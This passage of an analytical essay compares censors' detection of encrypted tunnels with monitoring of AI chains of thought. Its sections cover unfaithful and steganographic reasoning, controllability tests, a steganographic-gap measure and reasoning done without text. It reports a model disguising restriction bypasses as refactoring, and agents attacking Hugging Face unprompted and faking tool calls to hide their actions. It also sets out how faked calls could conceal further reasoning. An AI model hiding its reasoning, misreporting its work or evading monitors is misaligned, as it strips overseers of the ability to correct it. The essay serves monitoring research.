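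Developers of the affected tools began adapting in January 2022, and their changes still worked in February 2023. In an appendix, Wu and colleagues reported a follow-up test which found that China had stopped this kind of blocking as of 15 March 2023. According to a timeline in a later talk with the same title, the blocking began around the time of a major Communist Party meeting and ended two days after the parliamentary session that gave Xi Jinping another term as president. The government may have accepted more disruption during a politically sensitive period, or the rules may no longer have been worth running once the tools had adapted.

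### Recognising a tunnel by its shape

Random-looking traffic turned out to be easy to recognise, and the most widely used tools moved to tunnels that run over TLS. China began blocking some of these tunnels in October 2022. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *obfsgen* that the tunnels copy the TLS software of popular browsers, so an inspector who examines their bytes finds little unusual. Inspectors therefore now look at the size, timing and direction of the packets instead.

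Several studies have measured how well this works on a real network, most of them with Merit, an American internet provider that serves about a million people. In *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting*, Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) looked for OpenVPN, the protocol commercial VPNs use most often. Their system flagged connections whose byte patterns or packet sizes matched an OpenVPN handshake, then contacted the suspected server to see whether it reacted like an OpenVPN server.

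The system identified 85.9% of plain OpenVPN connections and 34 of the 41 "obfuscated" configurations that VPN companies sold, some of which they had advertised as impossible to detect. Many of the disguises only scrambled bytes in a simple way or left the packet sizes unchanged. The companies also often placed disguised servers next to plain ones, which made the disguised servers easier to confirm.

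The system also flagged 3,638 connections in Merit's other traffic. The researchers found supporting evidence that 3,245 of these were OpenVPN. Even if the other 393 were all errors, the false-positive rate would be only 0.0039% of connections long enough to analyse. A single device made 2,580 of the flagged connections. It was apparently a set of smart lockers at a university that contacted their manufacturer every four minutes. The system identified the protocol correctly, but a rule against VPNs would have cut off the lockers.

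*Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) describes how to detect proxies by a feature nearly all of them share, a TLS handshake inside another connection. When a browser opens an HTTPS page through an encrypted proxy, it performs a TLS handshake with the website inside its connection to the proxy. The inspector can't read this inner handshake, but can see a short message go out, a reply of several thousand bytes come back, and more messages follow in a predictable order. This pattern helps distinguish proxy traffic because ordinary connections rarely contain a second handshake.

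In a 30-day test on more than 110 million connections, this method detected over 70% of connections from each of the four most widely used proxy protocols. It wrongly flagged at most 0.0544% of ordinary TLS connections. Random padding made detection harder but didn't prevent it. Detection rates fell to between 13% and 37% when a proxy carried several streams of data in one connection, because packets from different streams mixed together.

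Wrongly flagging even one in about two thousand legitimate connections could be a problem for a national firewall, because proxy connections are rare. The researchers expected that such a firewall would flag more legitimate connections than proxied ones, and they warned against using their results to call any of the tools "broken".

Timing can also reveal a proxy. A proxy acknowledges a packet as soon as it arrives, but the website's reply has to come from further away, so the gap between the two is longer than is normal on a direct connection. Xue, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used this gap to detect proxies in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*. When a test client visited 5,000 popular sites through a disguised proxy, the method could detect at least one connection for about 80% of the sites. Adding random delays to packets could make the gap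 even longer.

Some censors can now buy this kind of analysis. In September 2025 someone leaked 572 GiB of documents, source code and software from Geedge Networks. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib et al., 2026) says the company builds censorship software for China and authoritarian governments elsewhere. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker et al., 2026) describes the leak as the first of a commercial DPI product's source code. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) notes that the code uses packet sizes and directions to identify tools for evading censorship, and that Geedge has exported its products to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

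Tunnels can also change the shape of their traffic. Hussain and colleagues made proxy connections resemble traffic from particular websites, and the share detected by their nested handshakes fell from over 85% to about 3%, with a false-positive rate of 1%. When they trained a different detector on examples of every disguise in use, it still recognised 77% of the proxy traffic, so detection depends heavily on which disguises the inspector has already seen.

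### Blocking what the inspector can't read

An inspector who can't read a connection can still block it. The main constraint is collateral damage, the harm from blocking traffic that the censor would rather let through. Xue and colleagues argue that this harm, in lost business or public anger, is the only thing that stops censors from shutting off the internet and blocking every proxy at once. Some governments have accepted the harm for a time. Egypt and Libya have disconnected their entire countries, and by 2013 Iran had repeatedly blocked all encrypted traffic.

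Blocking unreadable traffic causes much less disruption when few people depend on it. Fully encrypted protocols were a good target because hardly any ordinary software sends random-looking bytes from the first packet. A censor can't block TLS the same way now that nearly every website uses it, which is also why tunnel designers chose TLS as a disguise.

Blocking also causes little disruption when people can easily switch to something easier to inspect. In March 2022 Russia's filtering system blocked connections that used the standard version of QUIC, the encrypted replacement for TCP. Browsers usually fall back to TLS over TCP when QUIC fails, so the sites could still load. In December 2024 Uzbekistan blocked QUIC connections that used Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the name of the site.

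An inspector can also make its mistakes less harmful by slowing traffic instead of blocking it. Rain, a South African internet provider, slowed VPN connections by more than 90% in early 2021 to enforce the terms of its data plans.

A stricter approach is to allow only traffic that looks normal, and Wu, Du and colleagues report that censors are increasingly moving toward this. The inspector then no longer needs a signature for each new tunnel. But normal traffic varies between networks and changes over time, so the list of exceptions needs constant updating.

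China's firewall stopped a whole class of tunnels without reading any of them, which weakens the argument from encryption. Whether an agent's developer could do the same depends on how often ordinary agent text would fail a test for readability.

### The cost of a rule against unreadable agent text

The developer of an AI agent is in a good position to enforce such a rule, because the program that carries out the agent's tool calls could hold a call whenever the monitor couldn't interpret the reasoning before it. The program could then stop the task, prompt the model for an explanation or refer the case to a person.

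Counting bits would be almost useless for checking whether an agent's text is readable. Agents often handle file fingerprints, encoded images and compressed code, which would pass the Great Firewall's tests for text because they consist of printable characters, but which make no sense to a human reader. Checking readability would require a judgement about meaning, probably from another language model, which would also have to handle unfamiliar languages and specialist notation. The firewall's tests do not exempt Chinese, which shows how easily a test for readable text can leave out a language that millions of people use.

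Even with a small error rate, a false alarm would become likely over a long enough task. Suppose the judge wrongly rejected 0.6% of an agent's messages, the share of ordinary connections that China's rules would have blocked. If the errors were independent, an agent that wrote 200 messages would have about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the errors would probably cluster by task. An agent examining compressed files might trigger the rule constantly, while one renaming holiday photos might never trigger it.

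A false alarm could do less harm when monitoring an agent than it does at a firewall. A firewall that blocks harmless traffic cuts off strangers, who may not know why their connection failed. A developer can pause the agent and check, which takes some time and computing power. Asking the model to restate its reasoning would take the least, but a clear explanation written afterwards might not match the reasoning that led to the action. Discarding the unreadable reasoning and running the step again would avoid relying on that explanation, but would take more time and computing power.

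A rule like this would also miss reasoning that looked ordinary but had a hidden meaning, and anything the model never wrote down. An agent that wrote innocent-looking reasoning to disguise what it was doing would face some of the difficulties that defeated SkypeMorph, because its reasoning would have to agree with its tool calls, their results and its final reply. But a monitor would have less evidence than an inspector comparing an imitation with genuine Skype. One mismatch wouldn't prove that an agent was hiding something, because honest agents also make mistakes and leave things out.

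The rule would disrupt less work if a developer adopted it while most agent text was still readable, because there would be few exceptions to stop. If models came to use private shorthand for much of their ordinary work, the rule would stop that work too, just as a censor who blocks TLS also blocks most ordinary web traffic.

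## Encoded reasoning

The argument from encryption depends on the inspected party being able to make its content unreadable easily. Website owners could do this because turning on TLS changed almost nothing about how a site worked. Hiding written reasoning is much harder for a model, because it would still have to use that reasoning to solve the problem. How much harder depends on what the model is doing with its text, and discussions often confuse four different things it could be doing.

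### Four kinds of misleading text

Suppose a shopper asks a model whether £20 will cover three items that cost £7, £5 and £6. They come to £18, so the answer is yes. The model's text could mislead or defeat a monitor in any of these ways:

- An unfaithful chain of thought is readable but doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. The shopper mentions being fairly sure that £20 is enough, and that remark alone leads the model to say yes. The model also writes out a correct addition, which played no part in the answer.
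- A hidden message is information the writer already has, concealed in other text. The model works out the total, then writes a poem whose eight lines begin with the letters of "eighteen". The total was ready before the poem began, so the poem only carries it.
- Openly illegible reasoning does real work in a form that outsiders can't follow, without any disguise. The model adds the prices using invented words for the running totals, such as "marn" for 12 and "tolo" for 18. A monitor can't follow the sum but can see that the text is strange.
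- Steganographic reasoning also does real work, but inside text that appears to be about something else. The model writes what looks like a soup recipe, and the wording keeps track of the running total. The model has to read 12 back from one line of the recipe before it can add 6 in the next.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes steganographic reasoning from hidden messages and openly illegible reasoning, because researchers have already shown that models can learn the latter two during training. Steganographic reasoning is a different skill, so those results are not strong evidence that models will learn it too.

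Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. Encoded reasoning means reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, whether or not it looks innocent, so it covers both the invented words and the soup recipe. Schulz and colleagues use the term only for the undisguised kind. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning interchangeably.

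Recent models have shown unfaithful reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a test in which testers changed the prompts for health questions and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had influenced the answer. The change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked unrelated to the change. In another test, on coding tasks that couldn't be completed honestly, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more likely to write that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as necessarily deliberate. Such euphemisms don't require a secret code, though, and probably don't make the model less accurate.

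Text that is merely strange is harder to classify. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage from OpenAI's o3 that is worded so oddly that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than its predecessors. The institute's evaluators could generally understand the reasoning but found more unclear phrases than in earlier models, some of which they expected context to explain. They tested single exchanges, and had preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become less legible in the later steps of a longer task, where agents do much of their work.

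Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model, according to Schulz and colleagues.

### Why reasoning in a code is harder than sending one

A browser and a server work on plain text, and TLS encrypts only what travels between them. TLS 1.3 adds little overhead, usually 22 bytes per record of up to 16,384 bytes of content, plus one round trip at the start of a new connection.

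A model uses its chain of thought to store intermediate results that it needs later. To multiply 47 by 36, it might write 1,410, which is 47 × 30, and 282, which is 47 × 6, then read both numbers back and add them to get 1,692. If it wrote them in a private notation, it would have to either convert them back or do arithmetic in that notation directly. The same fixed stack of layers would have to do both the conversion and the addition, which would leave less capacity for the problem itself. A person doing long multiplication in Roman numerals has similar trouble, because the numerals represent the same quantities but the person learned to do arithmetic quickly in another notation.

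Errors also accumulate in encoded reasoning, whereas a server either recovers a TLS message exactly or rejects it. A model that misreads its own code at one step carries the mistake into the next. If it misread 1% of its steps at random, a chain of 100 steps would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one mistake. The model might detect some of these mistakes, but it would have to write its corrections in the code as well.

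Homomorphic encryption lets cryptographers compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. It is typically slower than ordinary computation by several orders of magnitude, which is why websites don't use it to serve pages. Even with mathematics designed for the purpose, working in a code takes far more computation than sending a finished message in one.

A model could avoid this drawback by doing all the reasoning in its activations and encoding only the result. The encoded result would be a hidden message, like the poem, and the model could use this method only for problems it can solve without writing down steps.

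### What an unfamiliar language costs a model

Ordinary human languages provide an indirect test, because models have read far more of some than of others. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) found that controlling which language a model thinks in reduces its accuracy. Part of that loss might come from the model having worse ideas in a language it knows less well. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) helps to separate the effect of worse ideas from the effect of the language they are written in. The researchers gave models chains of thought in Swahili and Telugu, either as written or translated into English. The models usually answered more accurately with the English version, even though the meaning was the same. The researchers suggest that this comes from training on mostly English text.

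Millions of people speak Swahili, and models have at least seen it in use. They would have seen much less of a private code, or none, so using one would probably hurt their performance more. But if this loss comes from lack of practice, practice could reduce it.

Models can partly read a code they haven't seen before. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) disguised the inputs of familiar tasks with a substitution cipher, which consistently swaps one piece of text for another, and compared the results with those from irreversible swaps. Six models did better with the reversible cipher on all four datasets. The difference was small, but the models' internals gave some evidence that they were deciphering the input. A model that has deciphered a question can still write its reasoning in English, so this ability is only part of what encoded reasoning requires.

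In October 2025, Guo and colleagues tested whether models could reason in ciphered text and found that they struggled. Anwar and colleagues reviewed that study and an earlier one and concluded that models can reason in simple codes when told to, but less well as what they have to write becomes more complex.

One possible reason is that encoding and problem-solving compete for the same computation. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a one-week student project, put unusual constraints on the text that models wrote while solving problems. The students looked for signs that the models translated their reasoning into words that met the constraints and then used those words to reach the answer. They found little evidence of this apart from a few hand-picked transcripts. Their best guess was that translation took computation away from problem-solving, and took more as the constraints became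 stranger. A short project can't establish the mechanism, but the guess fits the multiplication example, in which the same layers have to do both jobs.

### Can a model control its own chain of thought?

To hide its reasoning, a model would have to control what it writes while thinking. Researchers call this ability chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured it with a set of more than 13,000 tasks called CoT-Control. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark, such as a difficult science question or a software bug, with one instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to write only in lowercase, add a given word to every sentence, or avoid words the problem naturally calls for, such as "chromosome" in a question about genetics. The score is the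 share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They usually understood their instructions, and many wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept doing so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions in 61.9% of its final answers but only 2.7% of its chains of thought, so its difficulty was specific to the reasoning.

Larger models had somewhat more control, and all had less when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its score slightly. The researchers also used an automated search for prompts that would increase control. The prompts it found worked well on the instructions used in the search but poorly on new ones.

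A monitor can still read reasoning that follows these instructions, such as reasoning written in lowercase English. OpenAI used them as a stand-in for the ability to evade a monitor, which is hard to test in models that aren't trying to evade one. A low score is therefore more informative than a high score. A model that can't keep to lowercase while it thinks is unlikely to keep up a private code, which may be beyond even a model that passes the lowercase test. The test also applies only to deliberate hiding. If training gradually pushed a model's reasoning into private shorthand, the model could write that way without being able to control its reasoning.

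Schulz and colleagues mention three possible explanations for the absence of steganographic reasoning in production models: lack of control, little direct pressure from developers on the chain of thought to hide anything, and the difficulty of learning the skill. In March, lack of control looked like a strong explanation.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

The results for GPT-6 Astra weakened it six months later. In the system card, OpenAI compared models on chains of thought of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control and Astra tends to write shorter ones. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. Astra led on all three sets of questions that OpenAI reported and on all eight types of instruction.

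In UK AISI's own test, Astra complied on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's control fell considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

The March study found that reinforcement learning reduced control. In one small open-weight model, the score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. Astra's control instead increased during reinforcement learning, which fits the later OpenAI study of what affects monitorability. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the card.

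The system card gives two examples of what Astra can do. In one, a physics question about decaying particles came with an instruction to alternate uppercase and lowercase letters throughout the reasoning. GPT-5.5 Thinking spent much of its chain of thought on whether and how to follow the instruction, but did not follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol used a line of symbols instead, which avoided letters but did not follow the instruction either. Astra alternated uppercase and lowercase from the first word and worked through the calculation that way. All three models answered correctly.

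The other example was a quiz question about which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", with an instruction to think about anything except the question. Both older models soon named a candidate, William Clark, in their reasoning. Astra instead wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then gave the right answer.

Neither of Astra's odd-looking texts is encoded reasoning. The physics calculation is written in alternating capitals, but anyone can read it, and it includes every step. The description of the desk contains no reasoning, because recalling a name doesn't take any written steps. It would be steganographic reasoning if Astra worked out the physics inside the description of the desk.

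### Reasoning that a task depends on

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide its reasoning from a monitor. It gave the model a software task and an unrelated maths problem, and told it to solve the problem without the monitor noticing and conceal the answer in its code. The testers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, so that it couldn't work out the answer in its activations alone.

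Astra could solve the maths problems, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions detected the maths every time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost completely on some problems that it usually solved when they were its only task. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide reasoning that a task depends on, and that the risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks a model can do without a chain of thought.

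That conclusion may be somewhat too reassuring. The monitor was already looking for unrelated maths, which is easy to tell apart from comments about software. Reasoning about how to sabotage a program uses much the same vocabulary as reasoning about how to repair it, so it might be harder for a monitor to pick out. A model may also need to hide only a small part of its work. The agent that renamed holiday photos could have openly listed every known date, which would have helped it guess the missing ones, and left out only its decision to guess.

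The training evidence supports OpenAI's broader point. In September 2026 Schulz and colleagues reported that models learn steganographic reasoning much less readily than hiding messages or reasoning in openly illegible text, although some did learn it in favourable conditions.

OpenAI's next version of Astra, released in November, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to its system card, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz added that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

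### Measuring hidden content by its usefulness

A monitor that looks for strange text can flag a harmless quirk, which o3's odd wording may have been, and can miss a code that looks normal. The usual statistical remedy is to compare a suspicious text with a large sample of innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for model reasoning, because collecting an innocent sample requires knowing which texts have nothing hidden in them. Normal reasoning also differs between models, so a sample from one may be a poor guide to another. Censors who allow only normal-looking traffic have a similar difficulty.

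Anwar and colleagues instead measure what readers can do with a text. An encrypted page still holds all its information, but only a reader with the key can use it. If a text contains something hidden, it should help a reader who knows the code more than one who doesn't.

Their method needs two readers of similar ability. The receiver knows the code, if there is one, and the sentinel is a trusted model that doesn't. The auditor gives both the same task, first without the text and then with it, and scores their answers. If the score is accuracy, the calculation has two steps:

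1. For each reader, subtract its accuracy without the text from its accuracy with it. The result is how much usable information the text gives that reader.
2. Subtract the sentinel's gain from the receiver's gain. The result is the steganographic gap.

A positive gap means that the text contains something the receiver can use and the sentinel can't. Suppose both readers answer 50% of a set of questions correctly without any help. With three different texts, they might score as follows:

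| Text | Receiver's accuracy | Sentinel's accuracy | Steganographic gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning about the questions | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| A soup recipe with the reasoning encoded in it | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| A description of a sunlit desk with nothing encoded in it | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The gap divided by the receiver's gain is the share of the useful content that only the receiver can reach. For the soup recipe, this share is 30/40, or 75%.

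The first subtraction allows for some difference in ability between the readers. If the receiver improved from 70% to 90% and the sentinel from 50% to 70%, both would have gained 20 points and the gap would be zero.

In principle this method can find a code that no statistical test of the text could detect, because it depends on what readers do, not on how the text looks. The invented words and the soup recipe could produce the same gap, so the scores alone can't show whether the text was disguised. An unfaithful chain of thought might produce no gap. For example, the correct but irrelevant addition would help both readers equally, even though it played no part in the model's answer.

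A suitable sentinel is hard to find. It has to be about as capable as the model under test, or an honest but difficult argument could help the receiver more than the sentinel and look like a code. It also has to be unable to read the code, which rules out a copy of the same model and may rule out others trained on similar data. The size of the gap depends on the task. An auditor who tested the soup recipe with questions about cooking would find no gap, because the hidden part concerns a shopping bill.

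A developer can at least attempt this test, since it can run its own model again with and without a given text.

### How cheap unreadable reasoning is

As of December 2026, models mostly can't hide the reasoning that a hard task depends on without doing worse at the task. They can use simple codes but lose accuracy in more complex ones, and in the best test of a frontier model, the model couldn't conceal long calculations. Site owners who turned on TLS faced no comparable loss.

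Models reason less well in a private code because of how they have been trained, and this gap could shrink. English is a learned code too, and a model with enough practice in a private one might eventually reason in it just as well. Most of the effort would then go into training, and every copy of the model would have the skill. That would be much more like TLS, which engineers designed once and millions of sites then used.

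Models learn openly illegible reasoning more easily than steganographic reasoning, so such training is more likely to produce it. A monitor can notice illegible text, but steganographic reasoning would give no such warning. To reason steganographically, however, a model must solve the problem and maintain a convincing disguise at the same time, and failing at either would defeat the purpose.

Leaving something out is far easier than either. Astra's description of the desk took no extra effort because the question required no written work, and using a euphemism or omitting a motive is almost as easy on a harder task. The remaining protection depends on how much a model still has to write down, which shrinks whenever a model learns to do more of a problem in its activations.

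## Reasoning that is never written down

A middlebox that can't read an encrypted web page can still count its packets, block them, or store them in case someone obtains the key later. In no-CoT reasoning, a model reasons in its internal computation without writing any steps, so a text-level monitor has nothing to count or store. The nearest counterpart in packet inspection, though not a close one, is perhaps the work that the clinic's server does before it replies, such as looking up which cardiologists are free. Middleboxes couldn't see that work even when all traffic was plain text.

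How much a text-level monitor misses this way depends on how much a model can work out between one token and the next.

### Serial depth

The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra processors don't shorten such a chain. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits the serial depth it can reach before it has to produce the next token.

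Suppose a ball starts under the first of three cups, and someone swaps the cups two at a time:

| Swap | Cups exchanged | Ball is now under |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Cup 2 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | Cup 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Cup 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | Cup 2 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | Cup 3 |
| 6 | 1 and 2 | Cup 3 |
| 7 | 1 and 3 | Cup 1 |
| 8 | 2 and 3 | Cup 1 |

A toy model has to work out which cup hides a ball after eight swaps. The prompt lists the starting cup and all the swaps, and each of the model's four layers can follow the ball through one swap. By its top layer, the model has reached swap 4, with the ball under cup 2. If it must answer immediately, it can only guess. If it can first write "cup 2 after four swaps", its bottom layer can read that note when it processes the next token, and the model can follow the last four swaps to cup 1. A monitor can read the note too. A model with eight layers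 could follow all eight swaps without writing anything for a monitor to read.

The four-layer model could also find the ball without the note if it had learned a shortcut. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, which the model can compute before locating the ball. The first layer could merge the eight swaps into four rearrangements at once. The second could merge those into two, the third could merge those into one, and the fourth could apply the result to the ball. With this method, five layers would be enough for 16 swaps.

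Some problems have no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number and, each time, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors are secret. But the cup game shows that the number of steps a person would write down can be a poor guide to the depth a model needs.

### Recurrent depth and latent reasoning

A looped Transformer runs the same layers several times on a token before producing the next token, a technique called recurrent depth. The toy model could run its four layers twice and follow all eight swaps, one by one, without writing anything.

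A looped model can still write out a chain of thought and read it back, but it does more computation between words. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes an argument that monitoring a 32-layer model that loops twice is no harder in principle than monitoring a 64-layer model that doesn't loop. People worry about how easily the number of loops can rise. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, which is slower and costs more, but some looped models can be trained with few loops and run with more later.

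Huginn, a research model from 2025, used an average of 32 loops in training and could run with 64. Other looped models became unpredictable when researchers ran them with more loops than in training. The larger models published since Huginn have used fewer loops. Ouro uses four, and Loopie, the largest so far, uses two. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from an AI-written literature summary in the same post. Based on them, a small number of loops currently seems to be the best use of computing power, but nobody has published a test at the scale of a frontier model.

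The limit on unwritten reasoning also depends on what one token's computation can pass to the next. In an ordinary Transformer, results from the upper layers can reach the lower layers only through a written token. Some looped designs let the first loop on a new token use what the last loop computed for earlier tokens. A chain of unwritten steps could then continue across a whole passage of text, even with few loops per token.

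Fully latent reasoning removes the limit. The model feeds its activations back in as its next input, without first turning them into a word. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while the activations consist of thousands of numbers, so the model can also carry much more of its working from one step to the next. In the cup game, the ball's position after four swaps would be somewhere among those numbers, without being written out as "cup 2". Researchers call such intermediate results "neuralese".

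Researchers disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed that a model relies mainly on text if its reasoning never runs for more than 100,000 serial operations without being put into words. He estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 of these operations, so that model could have looped about 250 times and still met his test. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind mean little. Experts in circuit complexity, the field that studies what computations of limited depth can do, told him that a bound on depth has to be very low before it rules much out. In the cup game, for example, the shortcut let the model handle twice as many swaps with each additional layer.

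### How far models get without writing

Outsiders rarely know how deep a commercial model is, but they can test what it can do without writing. The usual measure is a no-CoT time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the time a person would need for the same problems. *Think Fast*, a study from June 2026, estimated it in four steps:

1. The researchers collected questions from dozens of benchmarks, including maths, puzzles, coding and detecting sabotage, with an estimate of how long each would take a person.
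2. They had the model answer immediately, without any written reasoning.
3. They scored the answers, corrected for lucky guesses, and fitted a curve showing how success falls as the human time increases.
4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of three minutes therefore means that the model, without writing anything down, correctly solves about half of the problems that take a person three minutes. The model itself answers much faster.

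GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from less than one minute to about an hour. The researchers used data going back to 2019 to predict that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Growing from 3 minutes to 30 in that time would require roughly one doubling a year.

GPT-6 Astra reached that range within three months. The same researchers tested it in September and published the results in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). It improved most on tasks that need long chains of dependent steps, and much less on some puzzles:

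| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The method partly failed for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks. The set contained too few long problems to show where Astra would start to fail. A direct fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which its scores no longer varied gave 9 minutes. Their final estimate was 8 minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

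Astra's horizon also varied widely by task. It was 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and 2.6 hours on judging from an agent's actions whether it was misbehaving. The median across the 16 benchmarks with a usable individual horizon was two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall figure. That median understates the improvement because it excludes the tasks Astra had practically mastered, but it's still a good reason not to treat "20 minutes" as a general planning ability.

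UK AISI found a similar jump using only maths problems, in a December 2026 report on monitorability by Taylor and colleagues. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered the report in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model the institute had tested. In September the institute's estimate for Astra was about 30 minutes, and it warned that the model might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the result.

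Astra can also make use of text that contains no reasoning. In the September test, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition maths problem raised its accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Extra tokens let a Transformer do more computation in parallel, though they don't make it deeper, because each one goes through the same layers. Astra's performance changed little on most other tasks, and it got worse on a test of strategic scheming with just ten extra numbers. The filler in these cases was in the prompt. If a model could get the same benefit from filler it wrote itself, a monitor might read a long, innocent passage while the model was working on something else.

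### The dispute over Astra's architecture

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the company had built it with recurrent depth. According to the report, OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the chain of thought legible, but some people at the company and elsewhere in the industry were worried about where the technique would lead.

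Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*, collected the criticism for Fortune. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed to an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

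OpenAI had a commercial reason to try looping. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, and business customers were complaining about their AI bills.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that he wanted to stop confused reporting from starting a race towards models that no one could monitor. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but said the reasons didn't depend on the architecture. Pachocki had a personal stake in the question because he was an author of the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI reported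 it in Astra's system card, which showed a decline from the previous model.

His statement ruled out the worst interpretation, that Astra did most of its thinking in neuralese, and some of the critics softened their position. But OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4, so outsiders can't turn "a factor of two" into a figure or check it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that the statement would also be true of a model with adjustable depth that OpenAI had set low for the moment. He asked whether the company could run Astra much deeper with little or no extra training, whether its ability to reason without text was above the trend, and whether the new design made very deep models a natural next step. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more concerned that competitors might take looping further even if OpenAI didn't.

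On Greenblatt's question about the trend, measurements published since then show that Astra reasons without text considerably better than forecasters expected, but they don't show why. Pachocki attributes much of the change to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published a few days later, he wrote that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't verbalise their reasoning.

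Doubling a model's depth may also far more than double its no-CoT time horizon. The *Think Fast* experiments on open-weight models suggested that the horizon doubles with only about 1.3 times as many layers. At that rate, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, enough to raise GPT-5.5's from 3 minutes to about 19. This doesn't show that looping caused Astra's improvement. The researchers aren't confident in the 1.3 figure, repeated layers probably help less than new ones, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's depth compares with GPT-5.5's. Still, nobody can assume that a modest increase in depth is harmless without measuring what the model can do with it.

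How much hidden reasoning an agent needs to cause trouble is also uncertain. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents faked some of their tool calls, so the transcript showed actions that hadn't taken place. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that an agent only has to work out in its activations how to fake a tool call, rather than a complete escape, because it can then use the fakes to hide further reasoning. The post's author doubts that twice GPT-4's depth is enough to plan this reliably, but thinks 10 or 20 times might be.

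### When a task needs written reasoning

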